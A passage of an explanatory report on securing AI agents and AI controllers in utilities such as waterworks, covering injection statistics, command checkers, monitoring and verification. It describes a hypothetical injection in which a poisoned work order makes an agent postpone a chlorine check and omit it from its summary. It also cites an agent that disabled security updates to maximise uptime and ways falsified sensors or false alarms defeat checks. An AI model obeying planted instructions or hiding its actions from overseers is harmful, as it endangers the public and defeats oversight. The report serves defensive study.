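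Running the model locally gives the operator control over all these parts, and the model keeps working if the connection fails. But the operator's own staff must then patch the software around the model and decide when to replace it. A large grid operator can probably do this, but a small waterworks may end up with a model that nobody has maintained for five years.

Staged release would very likely have contained the CrowdStrike outage, because the fault caused obvious crashes almost immediately. AI faults are often harder to notice. If an updated model makes a new mistake in one case out of 1,000, a trial of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it, since $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. A trial needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of showing the mistake at least once.

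That number is manageable for some jobs. California ISO's Genie reviews more than 500 requests a night, so six nights would provide enough cases. The operator could run the old and new models side by side and have staff examine only the requests on which the models disagree. This would not reveal mistakes that both models make, and results from six mild April nights are weak evidence of how the new model would perform in an August heatwave. The test set should therefore include past emergencies and deliberately difficult inputs, which CrowdStrike's 12 test cases lacked.

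Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is essential, but it does not undo everything the faulty version did. Although CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, machines stayed down for days because the fault had disabled the equipment that needed the repair. AI adds another difficulty because restoring last week's model does not reverse what the newer model did, such as changing a setpoint, helping approve a repair or writing controller code. Staff have to find and review those decisions one by one, which they can do only if the audit log records which version of the model, prompt and tools produced each one.

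## AI agents that take instructions from attackers

Attackers can take over an AI agent by getting it to read something they wrote, without altering its code or stealing its password. Ordinary programs are much less exposed to this. After such an attack, an audit log can show that the agent changed a maintenance schedule without showing that an attacker was behind the change.

### Why text can act as a command

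A waterworks might keep contractors' notes in an ordinary database. The database program can display or search a note, but the note's wording doesn't change what the program does next, because the program's commands are in its code and the note is only data. Programmers sometimes write code that mistakenly lets data run as commands, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Once a programmer corrects the code, that attack stops working.

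A language model has no such division. The owner's rules, an employee's request and the document the model is reading all arrive as one sequence of text, from which the model calculates what should come next:

$$P(\text{next output} \mid \text{rules},\ \text{request},\ \text{document})$$

The model receives the document and the owner's rules as parts of the same input, so both can influence its output. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the owner's rules priority. This makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in a document, but it still can. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the instruction comes from outside material rather than from the user.

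Suppose the waterworks has an AI agent that organises maintenance. It reads work orders, books engineers' time and emails the supervisor a summary each morning. Contractors submit work orders through a web form. An attacker breaks into one contractor's account and submits an order about a worn pump seal. In the order, the attacker includes a paragraph, written to look like one of the plant's own rules, with instructions to move the next chlorine sensor check to the following quarter and leave the change out of the summary.

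A human planner would probably wonder why a pump contractor was rescheduling sensor checks, but the agent may move the check, which it has permission to do, and send a summary that mentions only the pump seal. The change would look like routine maintenance in the log. If the sensor then sticks, the controller could dose chlorine based on a false reading for months.

The damage depends on the agent's permissions. If it could only propose changes, the supervisor would see the moved check before it took effect. If it could also silence alarms, the attack would be much worse. Investigators could find the cause later if the log kept the full text of what the agent read.

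Attackers have already found this kind of weakness in office software. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injected instruction extract data without the user doing anything. Criminals are now developing injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

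Attackers can also corrupt an agent's training data to bias its decisions before the owner installs it. They can steal its digital key and give orders in its name, which is easier when several agents share one key that never changes. Suppliers are another weak point, since an agent may use a malicious tool whose name resembles that of a legitimate tool, and a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results.

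### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its own AI tools to help them break in. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the findings Binance published five days later.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets (the systems that hold and send its currency) clicked a malicious search ad and installed a doctored copy of a common software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they offered a second engineer a fake job. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer, and the assignment ran malicious code during setup.

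On 20 October the hackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one they had tricked in June. That engineer's machine held a token, a stored digital pass that let its holder install software on the wallet system. Nine days later, working from the other engineer's computer, the hackers used the token to install their own program. The first transfers began at 20:05 UTC and took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

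Stopping the theft took much longer. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, after an internal alert had warned staff about large transfers and they had moved to suspend withdrawals. The suspension did not block every route out, and staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions the hackers had set up. An operator who stops an AI but not the pump commands it has already queued would have a similar problem. Binance's response froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

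Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. The attack otherwise relied on a doctored software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model." Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it stands to profit from fake interviews. But Segal's main advice, to run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, costs nothing to follow.

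Binance's findings fit this argument, but neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains how the hackers used the AI tool. They may have injected instructions, or they may have used the tool as the engineer whose computer they controlled could have. In the second case, better resistance to injection would not have helped, and the more important question is why the tool gave them a way to reach the wallet engineers' machines. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

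### How far an exchange resembles a utility

Much of this could happen at a utility, where engineers also have laptops with access to important systems and some are looking for other jobs. Segal points out that an engineer who is suspicious of a file from a recruiter has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search. An employer can promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, and a small waterworks could do this as easily as Binance.

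Getting from a laptop to the damage would take more steps at a well-designed waterworks than it did at Binance. Binance's hot wallets were connected to the internet and existed to move money, so the thieves only needed control of them. An intruder in the waterworks' office network would still have to get into the plant's OT network, work out which controller runs which pump, and overcome physical limits such as an undersized dosing pump. If the networks were badly separated, the intruder would not face the first of these obstacles.

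Recovery is also harder for a utility than for an exchange. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). A utility can't undo a poisoning by reimbursing the victim, and a large transformer can take years to replace. Subversion at a utility may also be harder to notice. Missing billions show up in an account balance within minutes, but a postponed sensor check may go undetected until the sensor fails.

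### What the five governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents around the start of May 2026. It covers five classes of risk, each with an invented example:

| Risk | The agencies' example | A measure they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker hijacks a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's broad access to approve payments | Give each agent only the access its task needs |
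| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over one of its components | Check permission at every request |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves |
| Structure | Agents accept each other's invented results, then choose a malicious tool that spreads instructions among them | Allow only approved tools and separate the agents |
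| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a bad payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Keep a single log of exchanges between agents |

The measure against privilege risks is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. The maintenance agent, for example, could read work orders and propose dates but not change alarm settings. The agencies also want access to expire when a job is finished. Expiring access would have helped at Binance, where a token left on an engineer's computer could still install software on the wallet system.

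The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The owner can then see which agent did what, and can cut one off without stopping the rest. But the identity does not show whose instructions the agent was following. In the purchasing example, the logs looked legitimate because the hijacked agent acted under its own name.

The agencies want a person to approve any consequential action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could persuade an agent that made this decision not to ask. The agencies also advise owners to classify actions by their likely impact and by whether they can be reversed. For example, operators can restore a changed inspection date if they notice in time, but they can't recall water that has already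 reached the town.

The agencies tell owners to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. Limiting what an agent can change protects the owner against both attackers and badly worded goals.

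Overall, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than their list of measures suggests. Read literally, this advice would rule out an agent that writes control programs for a chemical plant. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be eliminated instead of automated.

A small waterworks would struggle to follow all of the guidance, which contains more than 100 recommended practices with no order of priority. Some, such as having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, are beyond most small utilities. The guidance is also written mainly for office IT and refers readers to CISA's separate principles for AI in OT. For a small waterworks, denying the agent write access to controllers and logs is probably a better start than buying another monitoring product.

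### How often injection works

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest to test AI agents, together with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user.

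About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successful attempts accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$. But they are not independent. Opus 4.5 resisted every attempt in 24 scenarios, so its risk was concentrated in the others. An owner needs to know which kind of scenario the plant's own agent resembles and can't learn that from an average.

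The contest was in some ways easier than attacking a real utility, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But the rates also include failed experiments, often by inexperienced people, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate share of the successes. A real attacker could also practise on a commercial model first and send the utility only the attack that worked.

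In a more recent test, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates. It gave agents 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing errors and installing software, and planted instructions in places the agents would read, including files, file names and program output. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is probably higher than in the contest partly because the test included small and old models and did not require attacks to stay hidden. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so owners can't rely on refusals to warn them of an attack.

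Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of cases where attacks often worked. Attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time when separate AI filters were used to catch unsafe text. Adding stronger instructions to the agent's prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did their legitimate work less well.

In the test most relevant to utilities, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in technical documents, such as specification sheets, that a model then used to write compliance records. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small open models. Four kinds of attack worked on Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked considerably more often than the average. Small open models, which appeal to utilities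 that want to run AI on their own premises, were by far the easiest to subvert in this test.

OpenAI's figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, are better. Cross reports that it resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in OpenAI's October 2026 tests. Nearly 3% of indirect injections, the kind of attack in the poisoned work order, therefore still succeeded. These results can't be ranked against one another because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ.

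Testers are still finding successful attacks. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims in *FrontierBreach* that it successfully attacked frontier models from every provider during realistic office work. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its contest through August 2026, using scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm.

### A tolerable rate or firm limits

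Some people think developers can reduce injection to a tolerable rate, as banks do with card fraud, and there is some evidence for this. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because contestants had designed some of the attacks against the older one and none against the newer. Still, the large differences between models of similar ability suggest that training matters.

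However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. Attackers also benefit from better AI, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests that more capable models may remain vulnerable as attacks improve too.

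The comparison with card fraud also fails because the same attack can work against many systems. In the contest, attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. If 500 waterworks use the same agent, one good attack could work at many of them on the same morning. A region can't easily absorb simultaneous failures of its water supply the way a bank can absorb a predictable number of frauds each day.

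Others argue that only limits on what an agent can do provide real assurance. 이 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, wrote the column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* in response to the Binance theft. 이 argues that telling an AI to ignore outside instructions is not enough, so companies should separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from several AI developers, also call for systems that restrict agents' abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling what the agents do next.

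One such design makes the agent plan before it reads anything from outside. The maintenance agent would receive the supervisor's request and commit to two steps, reading the new work orders and booking an engineer for each. Ordinary software would then block any other step. The poisoned work order could still put false details into the pump booking, but it could not add a step that moves the chlorine check. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. However, it makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't change its plan when a work order legitimately calls for something unexpected.

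Even when an agent's permissions are limited, an attacker can misuse the ones that remain. The contest's designers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, and a simple list of permissions often can't stop those. For example, an agent that needs to reschedule inspections can reschedule the wrong one. The owner could require approval for changes to safety equipment, or use a command checker, a small fixed program that can refuse a command before it reaches the equipment. A person giving approval should see the actual change and the document that prompted it, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's summary.

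The case for limiting what an agent can do is stronger in critical infrastructure because attackers decide how often to try. If one poisoned work order a week reaches the agent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the waterworks can expect one successful attack about every four years. An attacker who submits 20 a day can expect to succeed once every ten days. The waterworks can filter out some of these orders, but it has much more control over what a hijacked agent can do than over how many attacks arrive or how well the supplier's model resists them.

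A low rate of successful prompt injection may therefore be enough for an agent that only drafts schedules, provided someone checks the drafts. None of the measured rates is low enough to make resistance to injection the main protection for an agent that can change a chlorine setpoint, silence an alarm or load a program into a controller. Better resistance still helps with such agents because it leaves fewer hijacked agents for the other safeguards to stop.

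## Google's data-centre cooling and the checking of AI commands before they act

An owner who expects some of an AI system's commands to be wrong, or to come from an attacker, can have a separate program check each command before it reaches the equipment. Google did this in 2018, when it let an AI system control the cooling in several data centres. A chemical plant and a gas plant have since given AI direct control of some equipment. Checking commands can limit the harm even from an AI that nobody fully understands, but only if the checking program has accurate readings and correct limits.

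### From advice to direct control

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry it away. The cheapest way to run this equipment changes with the weather and the servers' workload. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for operators to review and apply by hand. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

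The operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could save the same energy without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded settings that broke the operators' safety limits and any whose effects it could not predict confidently. It then sent the most efficient remaining settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own list of limits before applying them.

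The second check ran on the local controller rather than in the cloud, so it would still have refused a setting outside its limits if an intruder had taken over the cloud software. It would, however, have accepted a wasteful setting inside those limits. Google kept the limits narrow and gave up some savings as a result. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the system switched to a neutral state. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules would take over without jolting the equipment.

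At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used historically. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. These figures cover only cooling, not the servers' own electricity. Because the comparison is with past energy use, other changes at the data centres may explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local controller refused a command or operators took over. An outsider could judge safety better from those figures than from the energy savings.

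### What followed in buildings and chemical plants

Google and DeepMind next tried a similar method on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a score which actions work best, with lower energy use earning a higher score. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the system handled limits. It considered about 100,000 combinations of settings at a time and kept only those that satisfied

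$$\mu + k\sigma \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is a predicted value such as a water temperature, $\sigma$ measures how much several separately trained networks disagree about it, $k$ sets how cautious the system is, and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the limit is 8°C, the prediction is 7.5°C and $k$ is 2. A disagreement of 0.2°C gives 7.9°C, which passes, but a disagreement of 0.3°C gives 8.1°C, so the system drops that combination.

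This makes the system cautious in unfamiliar conditions, provided the networks' predictions differ there. If the networks were all trained on the same misleading data, they may make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the settings, because software can block any value outside a range, but not on how the building would respond, because those limits relied on predictions. The building's own control system therefore checked every action and could change it.

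The AI and the ordinary controller ran the equipment on alternate days, and the equipment used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with the past, because both controllers ran in similar weather. The evidence is still limited, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. A learned controller in a working data centre later saved 14% to 21%, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has lagged behind the algorithms.

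Chemical plants offer some longer-running examples. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. Two valves must be set to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control could not do this well enough, so operators adjusted the valves by hand.

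Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning controller for the job. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced it. The controller first practised on a simulator. It then suggested valve positions, which operators typed into the plant's control system. After that, it moved the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, in which it used 40% less steam than manual control.

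During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The methods of Google's system had also surprised its operators. Such a controller may save energy through unfamiliar moves, but these make it harder for a person to recognise a bad command. Operators who have seen many odd moves turn out well may also let a dangerous one through. Staff at Yokkaichi gave a better reason for their confidence: the plant has separate safety instruments, and they could stop the AI and return to ordinary control.

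Yokogawa (2025) has since put several AI controllers in charge of removing acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The controllers work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the version of the company's main control system that went on sale on 19 November 2026 includes AI functions as standard. All these results come from Yokogawa, which sells the systems. It reports no problems during the year-long test at Yokkaichi, but does not say how often operators or safety equipment stepped in at either plant.

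Owners can gather some evidence of their own before handing over control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the AI calculates commands from live readings, but software only logs them for comparison with the existing controller's. The AI would then take supervised control of some non-critical equipment. Shadow mode can expose absurd commands without risk to the plant, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to sensible-looking ones, because the existing controller is still running it.

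### A simple controller behind a complex one

Google's fallback to ordinary rules resembles the Simplex architecture, a general design that the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by. Small switching logic monitors the plant and switches control to the simple controller when the plant reaches a set boundary.

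With this design, engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. It can be a neural network that retrains every night, as long as the simple controller can recover from any state inside the boundary, so the position of the boundary is critical.

For example, an AI might control the inflow to a water tank with a floor area of 10 m² and a water-level limit of 4 m. The inflow can reach 0.10 m³ per second, and the simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds. In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve shuts and none leaves, so another 2 m³ enters and the level rises by 0.2 m. The simple controller must therefore take over at 3.8 m or below, with some extra room for sensor error. A much lower switching level would be safer against overflow, but the simple controller would take over more often and lose some of the AI's savings.

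Simplex also needs a safe fallback. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but a town's tank will run dry if the inlet stays closed. If a plant runs on AI for five years while its owner replaces pumps and adds pipes, the fallback's old rules may also no longer suit it. The buildings that Luo and colleagues studied avoided this problem by accident, because their ordinary controllers ran every other day. An owner could do something similar by returning to the ordinary controller for a day each month, which would also give operators some practice.

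### A safety rule for a water tank

Switching controllers at a boundary is abrupt. A command checker can instead reduce a dangerous command by just enough to make it safe. One common method uses what engineers call a control barrier function, which measures how far the plant is from its limit. For the tank, this is the gap $h$ between the water and the 4 m limit. The rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

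The gap between the water level and the limit may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its current size each second. The water can therefore rise fairly quickly when the tank is half empty, but must slow down as it nears the limit.

The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area $A$. Putting this into the rule gives the largest inflow the checker can allow:

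$$\text{inflow} \le \text{outflow} + \alpha A h$$

Suppose the level is 3.5 m, the outflow is 0.02 m³ per second and $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second. The inflow may not exceed $0.02 + 0.01 \times 10 \times (4 - 3.5) = 0.07$ m³ per second. If the AI requests 0.10, the checker cuts it to 0.07. At 3.9 m the checker allows only 0.03. At 4 m it allows only 0.02, which equals the outflow, so the level stops rising.

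The checker would cut the AI's request for 0.10 whatever the cause, whether a bad forecast, a planted instruction or a stolen password. The checker is also short enough for an engineer to read in full, unlike the AI.

However, the rule works only if the checker recalculates often enough. An inflow of 0.07 m³ per second adds a net 0.05 m³ per second, which would fill the remaining 5 m³ in 100 seconds. If the checker ran only every five minutes, as Google's AI did, the tank could overflow more than three minutes before the next check. The engineers would have to run it at least every 100 seconds or choose a smaller $\alpha$. For a five-minute cycle, $\alpha$ could be no more than 1/300 per second, and the checker would allow an inflow of only about 0.037 m³ per second.

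If the outlet pump stops but the checker's calculation still includes an outflow of 0.02 m³ per second, the AI can also fill the tank to its limit in about 125 seconds without breaking the rule. The engineers could avoid this by setting the outflow to zero in the calculation. The checker would then allow an inflow of only 0.05 m³ per second at a level of 3.5 m, so the tank would fill more slowly in normal operation.

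### When the sensor is wrong

Now suppose the level is still 3.5 m but the sensor reads 2 m. The checker calculates a limit of $0.02 + 0.01 \times 10 \times (4 - 2) = 0.22$ m³ per second, so the AI's request for 0.10 passes unchanged. Water enters 0.08 m³ per second faster than it leaves. The tank has room for 5 m³ more, so it reaches its limit in $5 / 0.08 = 62.5$ seconds, even though the checker has worked as designed.

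An attacker who can falsify the reading doesn't need to attack the AI or the checker. The AI may even be working properly when it requests the extra water, because it receives the same reading and the tank appears half empty. A second checker would not help if it used the same sensor. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms in Google's system, including two layers of verification, but none tests whether the sensors are right.

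The checker could look for readings that contradict each other. With a net inflow of 0.08 m³ per second, the level should rise by 8 cm in ten seconds. If the reported level stays at 2 m, either the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong. This would catch a stuck sensor, but a careful attacker could make the false reading rise at the expected rate.

A second level sensor gives better protection if it is independent of the first. Ideally, it should measure the level in a different way and send its reading over a different cable, so that one fault or intrusion can't corrupt both. If the checker acts on the higher of the two readings, an attacker would have to falsify both to overfill the tank, but could stop the inflow by making just one read 4 m or more. With three independent sensors and a checker that uses the middle reading, the attacker would have to falsify two to do either.

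A waterworks can also use an interlock that doesn't depend on the network. A simple one is a float switch wired directly to the feed pump, which would cut the pump's power when the water reached the switch, whatever the AI, the checker or the operator's screen indicated.

### Simulating a language model's proposals

The tank rule works because an engineer can write down how inflow changes the level. Some researchers are trying to check AI commands with a learned forecast instead. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues tested this on records from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant used in security research.

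TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, predicted the level in one tank over the next 24 time steps. If the forecast exceeded 1,000 mm, a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received the recent trend and extracts from a plant manual, and proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a drain rate and a duration. A fixed program rejected proposals that would add water or exceed the equipment's limits. For each remaining proposal, it subtracted the water that would be drained from the forecast, then chose the proposal that gave the lowest peak level.

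The researchers ran 15 trials, adding a sudden spike, a gradual drift or noise to the tank readings. They repeated the trials with two older kinds of forecasting network, LSTM and TCN, using the same rules for when and how to intervene. The system prevented five breaches of the 1,000 mm limit with TimesFM, four with LSTM and two with TCN.

That comparison is less favourable to TimesFM than it looks, because each forecaster decided for itself which trials were dangerous:

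| Forecaster | Trials with a forecast breach | Breaches prevented | Average cut in the forecast peak, all 15 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 | 48.5 mm |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 16.8 mm |
| TCN | 6 | 2 | 20.3 mm |

LSTM predicted only four breaches and prevented all of them. A breach counted as prevented if the forecast fell below 1,000 mm after the program subtracted the drained water. No water actually moved, so the experiment can't show whether LSTM missed real dangers or avoided false alarms. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction leaves out effects such as changing inflow and slow sensors.

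The system carried out no physically invalid commands, even though the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow. This result is useful, but a very simple check probably explains it. The fixed program already required every proposal to remove water at a permitted rate, and enforcing that rule doesn't require a forecasting model.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to defend a plant whose readings are false. The researchers describe the gradual drift as a biased sensor and the noise as corrupted readings. In a real plant with such faults, the water might have been at a normal level, and draining it could have emptied the tank, which the experiment would have counted as a success. When no proposal improved on the forecast, the system kept monitoring. That is a poor fallback for a tank that really is overfilling, and a Simplex design would have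 closed the inlet instead.

A full cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for many tanks but far too slow for equipment that has to react in milliseconds. A larger plant would need more simulations, because draining one tank can fill another.

### Guarantees fall as language models gain control

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed research on using language models to help control machines, vehicles and networks. They describe the pattern as "rising intelligence alongside falling guarantees", and sort the methods by what engineers can still guarantee:

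| What the language model does | Example | What engineers can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or plans in advance | LLM4PLC writes programs for industrial controllers | A good deal, because they can verify the result before using it |
| Sets goals or limits for a conventional controller | LanguageMPC adjusts a controller that drives a car | That the controller stays stable, if a filter screens the model's settings |
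| Issues commands itself | RT-2 moves a robot | Very little, beyond what an outside filter can enforce |

Guarantees in control engineering are usually conditional. An engineer might prove that the level in a tank will stay within 10 cm of its target as long as disturbances change the flow by no more than 5%. A language model's mistakes are also a disturbance, but nobody knows how large they can get, and the model's confidence can be just as high when it is wrong. Du and Chan consider finding a reliable bound on these errors the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

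The survey shows what an owner would have to take on trust, but it can't show that plants in the last group have more accidents, because it classifies published methods without measuring how often they fail. Even the middle group needs care, because a stable controller can still hold a plant at the wrong target. Du and Chan therefore recommend keeping the language model in a slow supervisory role and filtering its output. Some of the filters they describe pass safe commands and use a verified backup controller to correct unsafe ones, much as Simplex does.

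### A hundred false alarms a day

A command checker can stop an overflow because an overflow breaks a physical limit, but many harmful commands break no such limit. For example, an attacker could get an agent to postpone a chlorine sensor check without exceeding any limit on flow or pressure. To catch such commands, an owner can use a simpler system to watch the AI, which is called trusted monitoring. The monitor has to estimate which commands are suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong.

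Suppose an AI issues 10,000 commands a day and one of them is malicious. A monitor detects 99% of malicious commands and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly catch the malicious command, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 9,999. Only about one alarm in 100 is real:

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

If each alarm takes three minutes to investigate, an employee will spend five hours a day on the 100 false ones and may well start dismissing them without looking. Malicious commands are likely to be much rarer than false alarms. If there is one a year, the plant would get about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. Letting the monitor block commands automatically would save the employee's time, but it would also stop 100 legitimate commands a day, some of which the plant may need urgently.

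Better detection barely helps, because even a monitor that caught every malicious command would raise the same 100 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. Owners can get closer to that ratio by monitoring fewer commands. If only 200 of the 10,000 commands could do serious harm, monitoring just those would produce about two false alarms a day, and staff could investigate both properly. A fixed checker could handle most of the rest by keeping them within physical limits.

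A second monitor might also help. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless commands, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless command only about once a day. The chance that both detect the malicious command falls slightly, to 98%. But two AI monitors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows how to fool one may fool both.

AI developers use models to monitor other models. Anthropic also runs monitors based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A utility should judge any monitor it buys at least as strictly, and should not use one in place of a command checker's limits.

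### Whether cheaper proofs make checkers affordable

A command checker has to be more reliable than the AI it checks. Engineers usually establish this by testing, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs. For example, CrowdStrike's 12 test cases all missed the fault that crashed its customers' computers. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every input the proof covers. For the tank, it could prove that the checker will never send an inflow above the calculated limit, whatever the request and reading.

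Such proofs used to be too expensive for most owners. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed because of a memory error, so a similar proof might have exposed the fault before release.

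Owners don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. But they need to read what the proof establishes, since an AI could correctly prove that the command checker never crashes without proving that it prevents an overflow. Someone who understands the plant has to state the property that matters. For the tank, that requires knowing its true area, its limit and how quickly the valve closes.

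A tank checker is far smaller than an operating system, so the proof was probably never its largest cost. Cheaper proofs should help more with the surrounding software, such as the code that receives readings and passes commands to the valve. They should also make updates easier, because a supplier could have an AI redo the proof after each security patch instead of leaving the checker unpatched for years. One supplier could then sell the same verified checker to hundreds of small waterworks, each entering its own limits.

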